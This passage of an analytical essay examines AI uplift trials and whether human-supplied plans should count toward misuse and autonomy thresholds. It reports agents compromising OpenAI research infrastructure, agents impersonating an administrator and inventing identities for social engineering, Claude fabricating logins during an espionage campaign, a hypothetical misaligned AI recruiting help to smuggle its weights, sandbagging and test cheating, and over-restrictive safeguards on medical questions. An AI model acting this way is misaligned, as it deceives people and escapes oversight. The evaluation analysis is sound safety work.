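Both sets of findings can be true, because a novice can gain the most and still end up with the worst result. A trial with novices can't show what experts would achieve with the same model, or vice versa.

The second person in each of Anthropic's pairs knew how to get good work out of a model, whatever the subject. In Anthropic's experience, the best scientific results require scientific knowledge, skill with models and often several rounds of work, and performance drops quickly when the user steers badly. Participants in the eight-week laboratory trial received a four-hour course, which may not be enough to teach this skill with models.

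### The case for testing people, and what it costs

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should focus on what people can do with a model. Most current evaluations test a model's answers or ask people to judge how harmful those answers are. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous material out of a model, usually ends when the material appears, without testing whether a user could do anything with it or could have found it with a search engine.

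They recommend at least three groups: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the first and third gives the uplift. The second shows whether people and the model achieve more together than either does alone, which can be expressed as

$$S = \frac{\text{person with model}}{\max(\text{person alone},\ \text{model alone})}.$$

On the molecular biology questions, $S$ is $25.3/49.2$, or about 0.5, so a developer that tested only novices with the model would have badly underestimated what the model knows. In the laboratory, overestimation is the greater risk, because a model's high score on questions is weak evidence that a novice can grow cells.

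They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold ratio. A trial that finds no significant effect would have to show that any effect is smaller than that. By that standard, the laboratory trial gives some reassurance about mid-2025 models, because its interval ends well below 5. But a fivefold ratio is a lenient limit for a catastrophe, since a model that made one four times as likely would pass.

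Few past trials come close to this standard. Vaccaro and colleagues list an OpenAI trial in which 100 people, 25 in each group, did research tasks related to biological threats. The ratio was 1.15 and not statistically significant. A RAND study of planning biological attacks had 15 teams and a ratio of 0.94. Anthropic compared plans for acquiring biological weapons in two trials. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1 in the first, which was significant, and 1.5 in the second, which was not. The model would have crossed a threshold set at a doubling in the first trial but not in the second.

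Larger trials are expensive and slow. The eight-week trial required a fully equipped laboratory and hourly pay for 153 people, and its models were several months old when the results came out in February 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. But there are very few trials to learn from so far, and high scores on biology benchmarks had led people to expect more uplift than the laboratory trial found.

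Developers don't run uplift trials for every model. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra's High classification in biology involved no novices. Anthropic says it may omit these trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1, urges the company to run more tests with people.

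Even a large, recent trial uses volunteers in place of criminals. In the laboratory trial, participants could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, and they went home after eight weeks. A determined attacker could keep going for a year, hire someone or simply get better at using the model. But participants did not face some of an attacker's difficulties, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do in secret. The limits on participants make the trial understate what an attacker could do with a model, while the difficulties they avoided make it overstate this, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

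### The same people with and without an expert's plan

None of these trials tested how much more people achieve with a model when an expert breaks down the task for them. The Los Alamos pilot offered expert help to both groups, but only when someone got stuck. The computer-based study gave everyone the same paper for one task. All of Anthropic's planning pairs included someone skilled at using models. No trial compared participants with and without such help, so its effect can't be isolated.

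A trial could do this with four groups drawn at random from the same pool of people. Suppose the results for a safe task were as follows.

| | No plan | Expert's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | 10% |
| Internet and model | 10% | 40% |

The model's uplift is 5 points without the plan and 30 with it, so the plan makes the model far more useful. But if 35% of people had succeeded with the plan and only the internet, the model's uplift would be 5 points either way, and the plan would account for most of the success. In a trial that gave the plan only to people with the model, 40% would succeed in both cases, so the results could not show which case was true.

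The quantity of interest is the difference between the two uplifts,

$$(p_{\text{model, plan}} - p_{\text{plan}}) - (p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{neither}}),$$

where each $p$ is the success rate of one group. Four smaller groups each contribute their own random error, so measuring this quantity as precisely as an ordinary trial measures uplift takes about four times as many people. For a trial like the one in the laboratory, that would be more than 600 participants, and even the original 153 were too few to detect a doubling of the odds reliably.

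## The argument for counting assisted abilities in misuse thresholds

In the invented trial with four groups, an expert's plan raised the model's uplift from 5 points to 30. A developer who saw that result would have to decide which of the two figures matters for a misuse threshold. The case for the larger one starts from three premises:

1. A misuse threshold exists to stop people from causing severe harm with a model's help.
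2. That harm comes from what the person and the model achieve together.
3. Some of the people whom developers want to stop can supply the steps that the model needs.

If all three are true, a model that succeeds only with those steps could also succeed for a real attacker, so its success should count.

The argument also needs a fourth premise, that an attacker who has the steps does better with the model than without it. Otherwise the danger comes from the plan alone. Researchers can test this premise with an uplift trial, but no test of a model can settle the third premise, which is about which attackers exist and what they know.

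### Harm that a person and a model do together

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, that a threshold should follow the risk of harm. But it means a model can reach the threshold without changing, if someone publishes a plan for breaking down a dangerous task. The developer would then have to reassess models it released months ago. A threshold based only on the model would be more stable and easier to check, but it would miss some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

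*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a policy research centre in Washington, explains the dependence on other people with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what the actor already has, such as expertise, money, equipment and access. A model adds rungs, and the same few rungs can take one actor up to the gate and leave another far below it. In this analogy, a written list of steps is one more rung for an actor who has it, regardless of who wrote it.

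The second premise has a well-documented example. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into the systems of companies and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each move to a more serious stage, and made the final decisions about what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, the policy institute IAPS describes the human role as having shifted from operator to supervisor.

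Those few minutes may have mattered more than their length suggests. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or made things up, including logins that did not work, so the group had to check its results. Such errors might have ended a test of the model alone, but the group could discard them and carry on.

It is also hard to say who broke down the task. The group had built software that tracked the work and moved it from one phase to the next, and within that software Claude divided the work into smaller tasks for copies of itself. Someone assessing Claude's autonomy would have to work out who did what, but this is unnecessary for a misuse threshold because the organisations were broken into either way.

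The campaign provides much less evidence about the fourth premise. A state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude, though nobody knows how many. The group's main gain was probably scale, since Claude worked on several targets at once and made thousands of requests at its busiest.

### Planners who still need the model

Two objections to the third premise together seem to cover every case. The first is that a novice can't break the task down, because knowing how to do that is the scarce expertise. The second is that an expert can break it down but hardly needs the model.

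The first objection is often right, and where it is, a test with a supplied plan shows little about what a novice could achieve.

The second objection holds only if anyone who can plan a task can also carry it out. A retired caterer can plan a wedding dinner for 300 people but can't cook it alone. Other people know what a program should do but can't write it, or could write it themselves but would need years. A model that only follows instructions could be very useful to all of them.

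There are also people between the novice and the expert. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than a complete novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field may use the model to make up for what they don't know, while experts in the field itself are more likely to gain speed and breadth. These are plausible expectations, not measurements, and in RAND's trial of hacking exercises, novices gained more than technical people on the easiest attack. Still, the objection holds only if people who can plan a task can also carry it out, and many can't.

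How much a model helps the most capable attackers depends on how one measures the gain. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less relative to what they can already do, but point out that a modest improvement for them could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose that a model raises a state's chance of success from 60% to 66%, and an amateur's from 0.1% to 1%. The amateur's chance is now 10 times what it was and the state's only 1.1 times, but the state has gained six percentage points and the amateur less than one. The state would probably also do more damage if it succeeded.

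Anthropic had to weigh the need for a skilled user when it assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up such expert teams and materially increase their chances of success, but did not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. It therefore concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold, but said this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

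Anthropic considered how much scientific expertise and skill with models users needed. If assisted success counts, this should matter little here, because the imagined team has recent PhDs and millions of dollars and can supply or hire both skills. Anthropic's other reasons are better. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. The specialist the team lacks would bring new ideas and the judgement to abandon a bad plan, so the model's success should not count if a tester supplied those.

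### Twenty people who can write the plan

The number of people who can get the steps can change the verdict. In the earlier scenario where people flood an app store with junk, suppose that 1,020 people each try once. Twenty of them know the store's review process well enough to write a working plan. A model raises each of these twenty people's chance of success from 10% to 30%, so the expected number of successes among them rises from two to six.

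The other thousand can't write the plan. They have no chance without it, even with the model's help, so the model adds nothing for them. Then one of the twenty posts the plan online. Suppose a person who has only copied the plan succeeds 1% of the time without the model and 5% of the time with it.

| Who has the plan | Expected successes without the model | With the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
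| Only the twenty who can write it | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| The twenty and 100 of the others | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Everyone | 12 | 56 | 44 |

If $f$ is the share of the thousand who have the plan, the model adds

$$20\,(0.30-0.10) + 1000f\,(0.05-0.01) = 4 + 40f$$

successes. A developer that could tolerate fewer than ten extra successes would have to act once 150 of the thousand had the plan.

In every row, the model fails the developer's test when given only the goal and sometimes passes when given the plan, regardless of who else has the plan. These results would be the same even if only the developer's own testers could write the plan, in which case the model would add no successes.

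The bottom row also shows that publishing the plan does harm even without a model, raising the expected number of successes from two to twelve. The developer can do something about the 44, but not about these additional ten.

Real estimates have a similar structure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine attack scenarios using the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. AI systems from 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine. Less skilled attackers gained more in some scenarios, and more skilled attackers gained more in others.

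Nine security experts also gave estimates for one of the scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 1. The twenty, the thousand and $f$ are all quantities of this kind, so the verdict still depends on the kind of figure the experts disagreed about most.

### Plans that people copy, buy or generate

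Once an expert has written a plan, people with no expertise can copy it. People already share large numbers of written procedures for AI agents, known as skills, and most are harmless. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with examples and small programs, that an agent can open when a task requires it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in online collections.

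In one study, agents attempted 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without written instructions from people, called skills. The study excluded skills that gave away the solution to a particular task, so the rest contained general expertise about a type of work. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations of model and scaffold improved, by between 4 and 26 points, and smaller models with skills could match larger ones without them. One expert's text can therefore help many models, including ones the expert never tried. Short, focused sets of skills worked better than exhaustive ones, so a useful plan need not be long or hard to share.

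*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports a smaller rise in the pass rate on 15 security exercises. An agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts without skills and in 38 of 45 with a selected set. Three extra successes could easily be luck. But the agent failed only ten times without skills, so its failures fell by 30%. On the seven security tasks in SkillsBench, where the pass rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, failures fell by 27%. The two results may be closer than the title *When Skills Don't Help* suggests.

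Expertise can also spread through software. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that plans gene-editing experiments. Junior researchers have used it to complete such experiments successfully. According to IAPS, most components of the group's software in the espionage campaign were commercially available or open-source. IAPS expects less sophisticated attackers to acquire similar abilities. They would then have the group's way of organising the work without having to devise it themselves.

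People with money can hire someone to plan the task, and organised groups can pool what their members know. A specialist might refuse or go to the police, but harmful projects can often be split into requests that each look harmless, so a human or AI helper may not realise what the work is for.

Models are less dependable as a source of plans, at least according to SkillsBench. Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks. The agents scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, while skills written by people raised their scores by 18 to 25 points. Some of the instructions the agents wrote were wrong but stated confidently, and the agents never reopened others. Those models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones plan better.

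In that experiment, each model wrote its own plan. If a model can write a good plan and follow it, an unassisted test should already reveal the ability. For misuse, it is more worrying if someone gets a plan from a strong, well-guarded model and has a weaker model without safeguards follow it. A developer that tests the weaker model alone would miss what it can do with such a plan.

Copying helps less where the work is physical. Romero-Severson and colleagues stress that describing a biological procedure is very different from carrying it out, especially for people without relevant expertise. If they are right, a circulating plan would help amateurs more with attacking computers than with laboratory work. But Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that people exaggerate the barrier of hands-on skill.

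Evaluators can spread plans too. A tester who works out the steps that get a model through a dangerous task has written a plan that may not have existed before. A developer that published this plan to make its test reproducible would increase $f$.

### Experts who help too much

The remaining objection is that an expert tester who works with a model all day may give it more help than any real attacker could. The expert sees where the model goes wrong and writes the next hint to correct the mistake, as Ahmed and Khalil did when they revised their notes on lamp-making. An attacker can do the same only if they recognise the mistake.

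To decide which steps are fair, a tester needs to know which attacker the test represents. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, looked at how twelve developers' policies described attackers as of April 2026. A 2024 policy from the company Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with malicious intent, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. For weapons, Amazon's policy refers to someone who is not an expert in the subject. Nvidia's and Cohere's policies don't describe an attacker. A tester can reasonably guess what plan Magic's undergraduate could write in three months. Amazon's description only lets a tester rule out steps that require expertise, and without any description a tester can't judge how much help is appropriate.

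Zhang proposes that developers describe an attacker by six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes also determine how many attempts a test should allow. A patient attacker with a large budget might make a hundred attempts, while a hurried one might make only five.

A description of the attacker like this lets testers judge a list of steps. For each step, they ask whether the attacker could write it or, if not, could find it, buy it or get it from another model with the money and time available. They remove every step the attacker couldn't get in any of these ways and run the test again. If the model still succeeds, the success counts for that attacker. It's safer still if someone with the attacker's background writes the steps before seeing where the model fails.

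Suppose the list for flooding the app store has eight steps. Seven follow from Apple's public instructions, and one depends on knowing how its reviewers choose which apps to examine closely. A former reviewer on the testing team supplied that step. It should stay on the list if people like the former reviewer sell such advice or have already posted it somewhere. The testing team might find this out in an afternoon by searching for the advice, but not by testing the model further.

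Testers can also supply no steps and recruit people who resemble the attacker. For Mythos 5, Anthropic assembled five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of models. The teams had to work out their own plans for a catastrophic scenario, and all five plans had critical gaps. This design avoids the objection that testers gave too much help, but five teams can easily miss a plan that one team in twenty would have found.

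Like Vaccaro and colleagues, CSIS wants more tests with people. It wants American agencies to develop tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Chan and colleagues would also measure planning separately from troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Separate planning results would be especially useful here because they would show which groups can write the steps themselves.

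### What it costs to count too much

With enough help, almost any model can succeed at almost any task, since the help can include the answer. If a developer counted every assisted success, almost every model would soon cross every threshold, and the resulting restrictions would burden people who use the models for ordinary work.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave some idea of how stricter safeguards affect legitimate users. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which hand some requests about biology, chemistry and computer security to a weaker model. These would include some requests for legitimate scientific and security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive who called the company "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

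In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced these handovers in biology by about 85%, and said users would now see far fewer of them when asking about symptoms or laboratory results. People with everyday medical questions had therefore been getting a weaker model because of a weapons risk. Much of this problem came from filters that could not distinguish medical questions from weapons-related ones, and better filters reduced it without any change to the threshold.

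How much over-counting one should accept depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let $q$ be the chance that real attackers can get the steps and use them with the model to do serious harm. If the developer counts the assisted success and the danger is not real, it pays $C$, the cost of needless safeguards. If it doesn't count the success and the danger is real, the cost is $M$. Counting is then the better choice when

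$$qM > (1-q)\,C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

Vaccaro and colleagues hold that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm when the harm could be catastrophic. If it is 99 times as bad, the developer should count the success whenever $q$ is above 1%. Some results fall below even this low threshold. For example, $q$ might be one in ten thousand if the testers' steps included something that only a few loyal specialists know.

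In computer security, a false alarm can make people less safe because defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. CSIS warns against restricting these models so heavily that defenders can't get them before attackers do. $C$ therefore includes attacks that defenders would have prevented if they had had access to the model, so the bar for counting an assisted success should be higher than in a field where the model helps defenders less.

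Developers can reduce $C$, the harm from over-counting, by restricting an ability to people they have checked. The same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, which a model usually can't determine. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) therefore proposes answering such questions only for verified users. Anthropic took this approach at first with Mythos 5, offering it to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers and planning a broader programme. A university laboratory can probably pass such a check. Students, amateurs and researchers in countries where the developer can't check anyone will find it harder, so $C$ hardly falls for them.

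A developer that publishes its model's weights can't vet users, adjust a filter after release or recall the model. Its strongest safeguard is to withhold the weights, which takes the model away from everyone. Both $C$ and $M$ are therefore larger. The developer also has to estimate $q$ once, at release, for every plan that anyone might post in the years afterwards. A company that runs the model on its own computers can start with the plans that exist now, as long as it keeps looking for new ones.

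## The argument for excluding human help from autonomy thresholds

A plan that someone posts online can make a model more dangerous in an attacker's hands, because the attacker can read it. An autonomy threshold involves no attacker who could supply a plan, so the argument about human help runs the other way:

1. An autonomy threshold is about a situation in which no person directs the model.
2. A step that only a person supplied during the test would be missing in that situation.
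3. A success that depended on such a step therefore doesn't show that the model could succeed there, and shouldn't count as reaching the threshold.

Suppose a tester has a model run a small online postcard shop for a month. Every morning the tester tells it what needs doing, such as reordering postcards of the harbour or answering a complaint. The model does each job well and the shop makes a profit. In the second month the tester gives the model no instructions. It answers every customer politely but never checks the stock, and it runs out of cards on the ninth day. The first month shows that the model can follow a shopkeeper's instructions, but a threshold for running a shop without a shopkeeper should count only the second month.

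The first premise is true by definition, as long as "directs" doesn't cover every human influence. Anthropic's sabotage threshold, for instance, allows for a person having given the system its goal.

The second premise needs more care, because agents work among things people have written, such as manuals, old plans and code. If the shop's previous owner left a note in a shared folder saying to check the stock on Fridays, a model running the shop alone could find it, and the tester's reminder would add little. The test should therefore include the folder but not the reminders.

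This also applies inside AI companies, where agents have plenty of human work to draw on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) discloses that in July the company discovered agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

### Help from other AIs and from strangers

Another AI could send the reminder instead of a person, since agents already share work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, recounts how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. Testing one model alone would miss what such a group can do.

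But the possibility that another model could provide this help is a reason to test the models together, not to count a person's help. If a second model reminds the first to check the stock and the shop stays in business for the month, the pair has succeeded without human help. A tester's reminder can substitute for the second model's only if that model would have given it, which testers can check by running the two together. If no available model would give the reminder, the tester has provided help that no AI in the scenario could. A better planning model may later be able to give it, so the developer would have to repeat the test when one is released, even if its own model hadn't changed.

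A model could also get help by hiring or deceiving people who aren't directing it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights, which they treat as a mixture of misuse and misalignment. Agents have already tried some of the deception this would take. Moody reports that agents in an AISI security test invented human identities and used them for social engineering (manipulating people into giving help or access). On the wiki, OpenAI's agents posed as an administrator by using a name that differed from the real one by a single Cyrillic letter.

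Under METR's definition of autonomous risk, help that a model obtains for itself is part of what the model can do. A tester who hands over a plan skips the part where the model has to get it. Suppose that a model completes a task 60% of the time with an expert's plan and never without one. Of the people it approaches, 1% give it a plan, 2% report it and the rest ignore it. If it keeps asking until one of the first two things happens, and a report ends the attempt, its chance of completing the task is

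$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.02} \times 0.6 = 0.2.$$

This estimate requires the assisted success rate of 60%, so testing with a plan is worthwhile. But a developer who treated 60% as the model's autonomous success rate would overstate that rate threefold. The estimate also depends on how often people help the model and how often they report it, and measuring this requires a separate test.

### Assisted success as a warning

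A developer that waits for unassisted success before building safeguards may start too late. The results on OpenAI's and AISI's practice networks suggest that unassisted success may come only a year or so after assisted success. Safeguards against a model acting by itself take time to build, and the developer may need them during training.

This is a good reason to leave a safety margin, but not to say that the model has crossed the threshold. A safety margin is how far ahead of the threshold the developer starts to act, and it depends on a forecast about later models or better scaffolds, whereas a crossing is a fact about the current model. Shah and colleagues allow such forecasts, since they would have developers prepare safeguards according to when they expect a model to reach the threshold.

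The amount of help a model needed can suggest how wide the margin should be. Suppose that safeguards take $L$ months to build and that the developer tests every $m$ months, so it may notice an assisted success up to $m$ months late. If the length of task that models can complete alone doubles every $D$ months, the developer should start building when a model still needs a person to cut the dangerous task into

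$$k = 2^{(L+m)/D}$$

equal pieces. With six months to build, tests every three months and the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, $k = 2^{2.5}$, or about six. A success that took five pieces would be a reason to start now, while one that took twenty could wait. Monthly tests would reduce $k$ to about four, because the developer would lose less time before noticing.

The formula, like the earlier estimate of how long a human plan stays useful, assumes that only length makes a task difficult. If the person supplied the project's one good idea, success without human help could be years away, or it could come next month with a new scaffold. The formula also assumes steady progress. Shah and colleagues similarly assume that abilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the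 limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

If a developer recorded every assisted success as crossing the threshold, it would no longer distinguish between a model that can act alone today and one that might be able to in a year. The developer might need to restrict its own use of a model that can already act alone immediately, while more frequent tests and early work on safeguards could be enough for one that can't yet.

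### When a model may be hiding an ability

A model that detects a test might fail on purpose. In that case, its failure to check the stock would be deliberate, and the tester's reminders would have removed its excuse for failing. Counting the assisted success would at least reveal some of what the model can do.

If the model could have thought of the stock by itself, though, its success never depended on the tester, and the third premise doesn't apply. This is hard to find out, and assisted tests are unreliable for it because a model that is good at hiding an ability has no reason to stop hiding it when someone gives it a list.

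If a general prompt such as "Think about what you may have forgotten" saves the shop as often as "Check the stock" does, the model could supply the missing step once prompted to look for it. It may have been hiding the ability or simply not using it. Either way, the general prompt could go into a scaffold for every task, so the success would count as unassisted.

Testers can also look for signs of deliberate failure in a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also detected many cases of cheating. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

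Such checks may become less reassuring as models improve, since OpenAI warned in September 2026 that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that models may recognise tests more often. A developer with serious doubts like these has reason to take precautions whether or not the model has succeeded with help.

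### Research that speeds up before it runs itself

For AI research, the argument covers only some of the thresholds. Models that replaced all of a company's researchers would have to choose the projects and divide them up without help. For replacement thresholds, human-supplied steps should therefore be excluded, as they were in the second month of the postcard shop. But research could also become dangerously fast while people still plan every project. If AI does a share $a$ of the work, and does it $s$ times as fast as people would, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

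$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}.$$

The first premise is false for accelerated-research thresholds because, unlike replacement thresholds, they apply to a company that still has people in it. Steps that the company's researchers supply in their normal work should therefore count. If planning takes up 10% of researchers' time and AI does the other 90% of the work almost instantly, research goes nearly ten times as fast, even if the models would achieve nothing without the people's plans. In practice, experiments that need a lot of computing time would reduce this speedup.

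In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the source of the earlier figures for two-to-four-hour tasks, also gives estimates for longer tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes both sets of estimates.

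| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not account for the whole rise, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

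A researcher had chosen each of these tasks before an agent started on it. The figures are therefore relevant mainly to acceleration thresholds and only partly to replacement thresholds, because they measure what agents can do after a person has decided what needs doing. In its September report, OpenAI says that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that people set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

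The September report also shows that, over roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Counting assisted successes therefore more than doubles the total. The total that includes them is the relevant one for acceleration, after allowing for the time people spent intervening, and the unassisted total is the relevant one for replacement.

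### How fast research is going at Anthropic

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they would take people. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

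METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a larger effect. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). One possible reason this is higher than 1.35 is that Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. The share of work that models lead can therefore be a poor guide to how much they speed up the work overall.

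*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimated rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR also had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

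These results bear on acceleration thresholds but are little evidence of whether models could do without the researchers. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold of doubling the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

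People outside Anthropic would have had trouble noticing the faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when one adds Anthropic's unreleased models.

Controlled studies of individual developers also provide evidence about acceleration, though they cover only part of the work. In a METR study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. METR's follow-up, from February 2026, suggested a speed-up, but the comparison was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Neither study provides much evidence about the agents of late 2026, which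 can work for hours while the developer does something else.

### Whether models can supply the ideas

Replacement thresholds require another kind of evidence, because models that replaced a research staff would have to come up with ideas as well as carry them out. One possible test is whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people found recently and that the models have not seen.

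Testers would have to exclude any model that already knew of the method, because that knowledge would in effect give it the missing step. A high score couldn't show that the model would have thought of the method on its own.

The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents' research abilities more broadly, without internet access so that they couldn't use other people's solutions. Models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. None invented a fundamentally new method, and the best results used techniques similar to already published ones.

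Replacing a research staff may not require many fundamentally new methods, however. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic's claim that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those could still include the most important decisions. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

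The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck. He thinks AI will take over any work that someone understands well enough to specify as a task, and people will do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. On this view, models could complete every task that researchers write down and still not replace the researchers. A developer whose only threshold is the replacement of its researchers might then never reach it, however fast its research became.

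Narayanan also doubts that research will become so fast. In many software teams AI already writes nearly all the code, yet Narayanan sees them releasing software only moderately faster, with no clear improvement for users. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence of a larger effect, but only on well-defined tasks, and Narayanan's doubts are mainly about the rest of the work.

If research does keep accelerating, assisted success will give less warning for every other autonomy threshold. If testing and building safeguards still took nine months but the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, $k$ would rise from about six to 32. The developer would then have to start building safeguards when a model still needed a person to cut the dangerous task into 32 pieces.

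## Ways to write a threshold that handles both

A spammer who wants to flood an app store can give the model a plan, but an agent that works with nobody directing it has to make its own. A developer worried about both could write its thresholds in at least four ways:

- one threshold on the model's best performance with any help;
- one threshold on unassisted performance only;
- separate thresholds for misuse and autonomy;
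- a threshold for a named actor, with a stated allowance of help.

Suppose the proxy task is to get a simple app through the store's review, and the developer's policy requires safeguards at a success rate of 50%. Testers run a hypothetical model under four conditions. The novice's plan has the seven steps from Apple's public instructions. The expert's plan adds an eighth, based on the former reviewer's knowledge of which apps get a close look.

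| What the model gets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The goal and basic tools | 4% |
| A public scaffold as well | 15% |
| The novice's plan, without the scaffold | 18% |
| The expert's plan, without the scaffold | 60% |

Whether these scores trigger safeguards depends on the design.

| Design | Score that counts | Safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance with any help | 60% | Yes, all of them |
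| Unassisted performance only | 15% | No |
| Separate thresholds | 60% for misuse, 15% for autonomy | Only those against misuse |
| Named actor: a spammer with no inside knowledge | 18% | No |
| Named actor: a former reviewer | 60% | Yes, those against misuse |

The scaffold counts as unassisted here because it is general software that anyone can download.

### Any help or none

A threshold on best performance covers the case of the former reviewer, but almost every model would eventually cross it, since an expert can always put more of the answer into the plan. The developer also can't tell from it whether to screen its customers or restrict its own agents. Testing could go on indefinitely, because someone can always suggest a better expert. A developer that wanted a low score could briefly hire a mediocre expert and still truthfully say it had tested the model with expert help.

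Testing only unassisted performance is much cheaper. METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomous abilities is designed to take about a month and cost less than $2 million, so ten evaluations a year would cost less than $20 million. Testing this way catches a model that can work alone, including one that a thief has set to work, but misses everything the former reviewer could do with it.

It is also easy to game, because doing less work lowers the score. Testers can use a poor scaffold, set a small budget or throw out successful runs as faulty. METR's guidelines treat a significant drop in the score after testers exclude or repeat runs as evidence of gaming.

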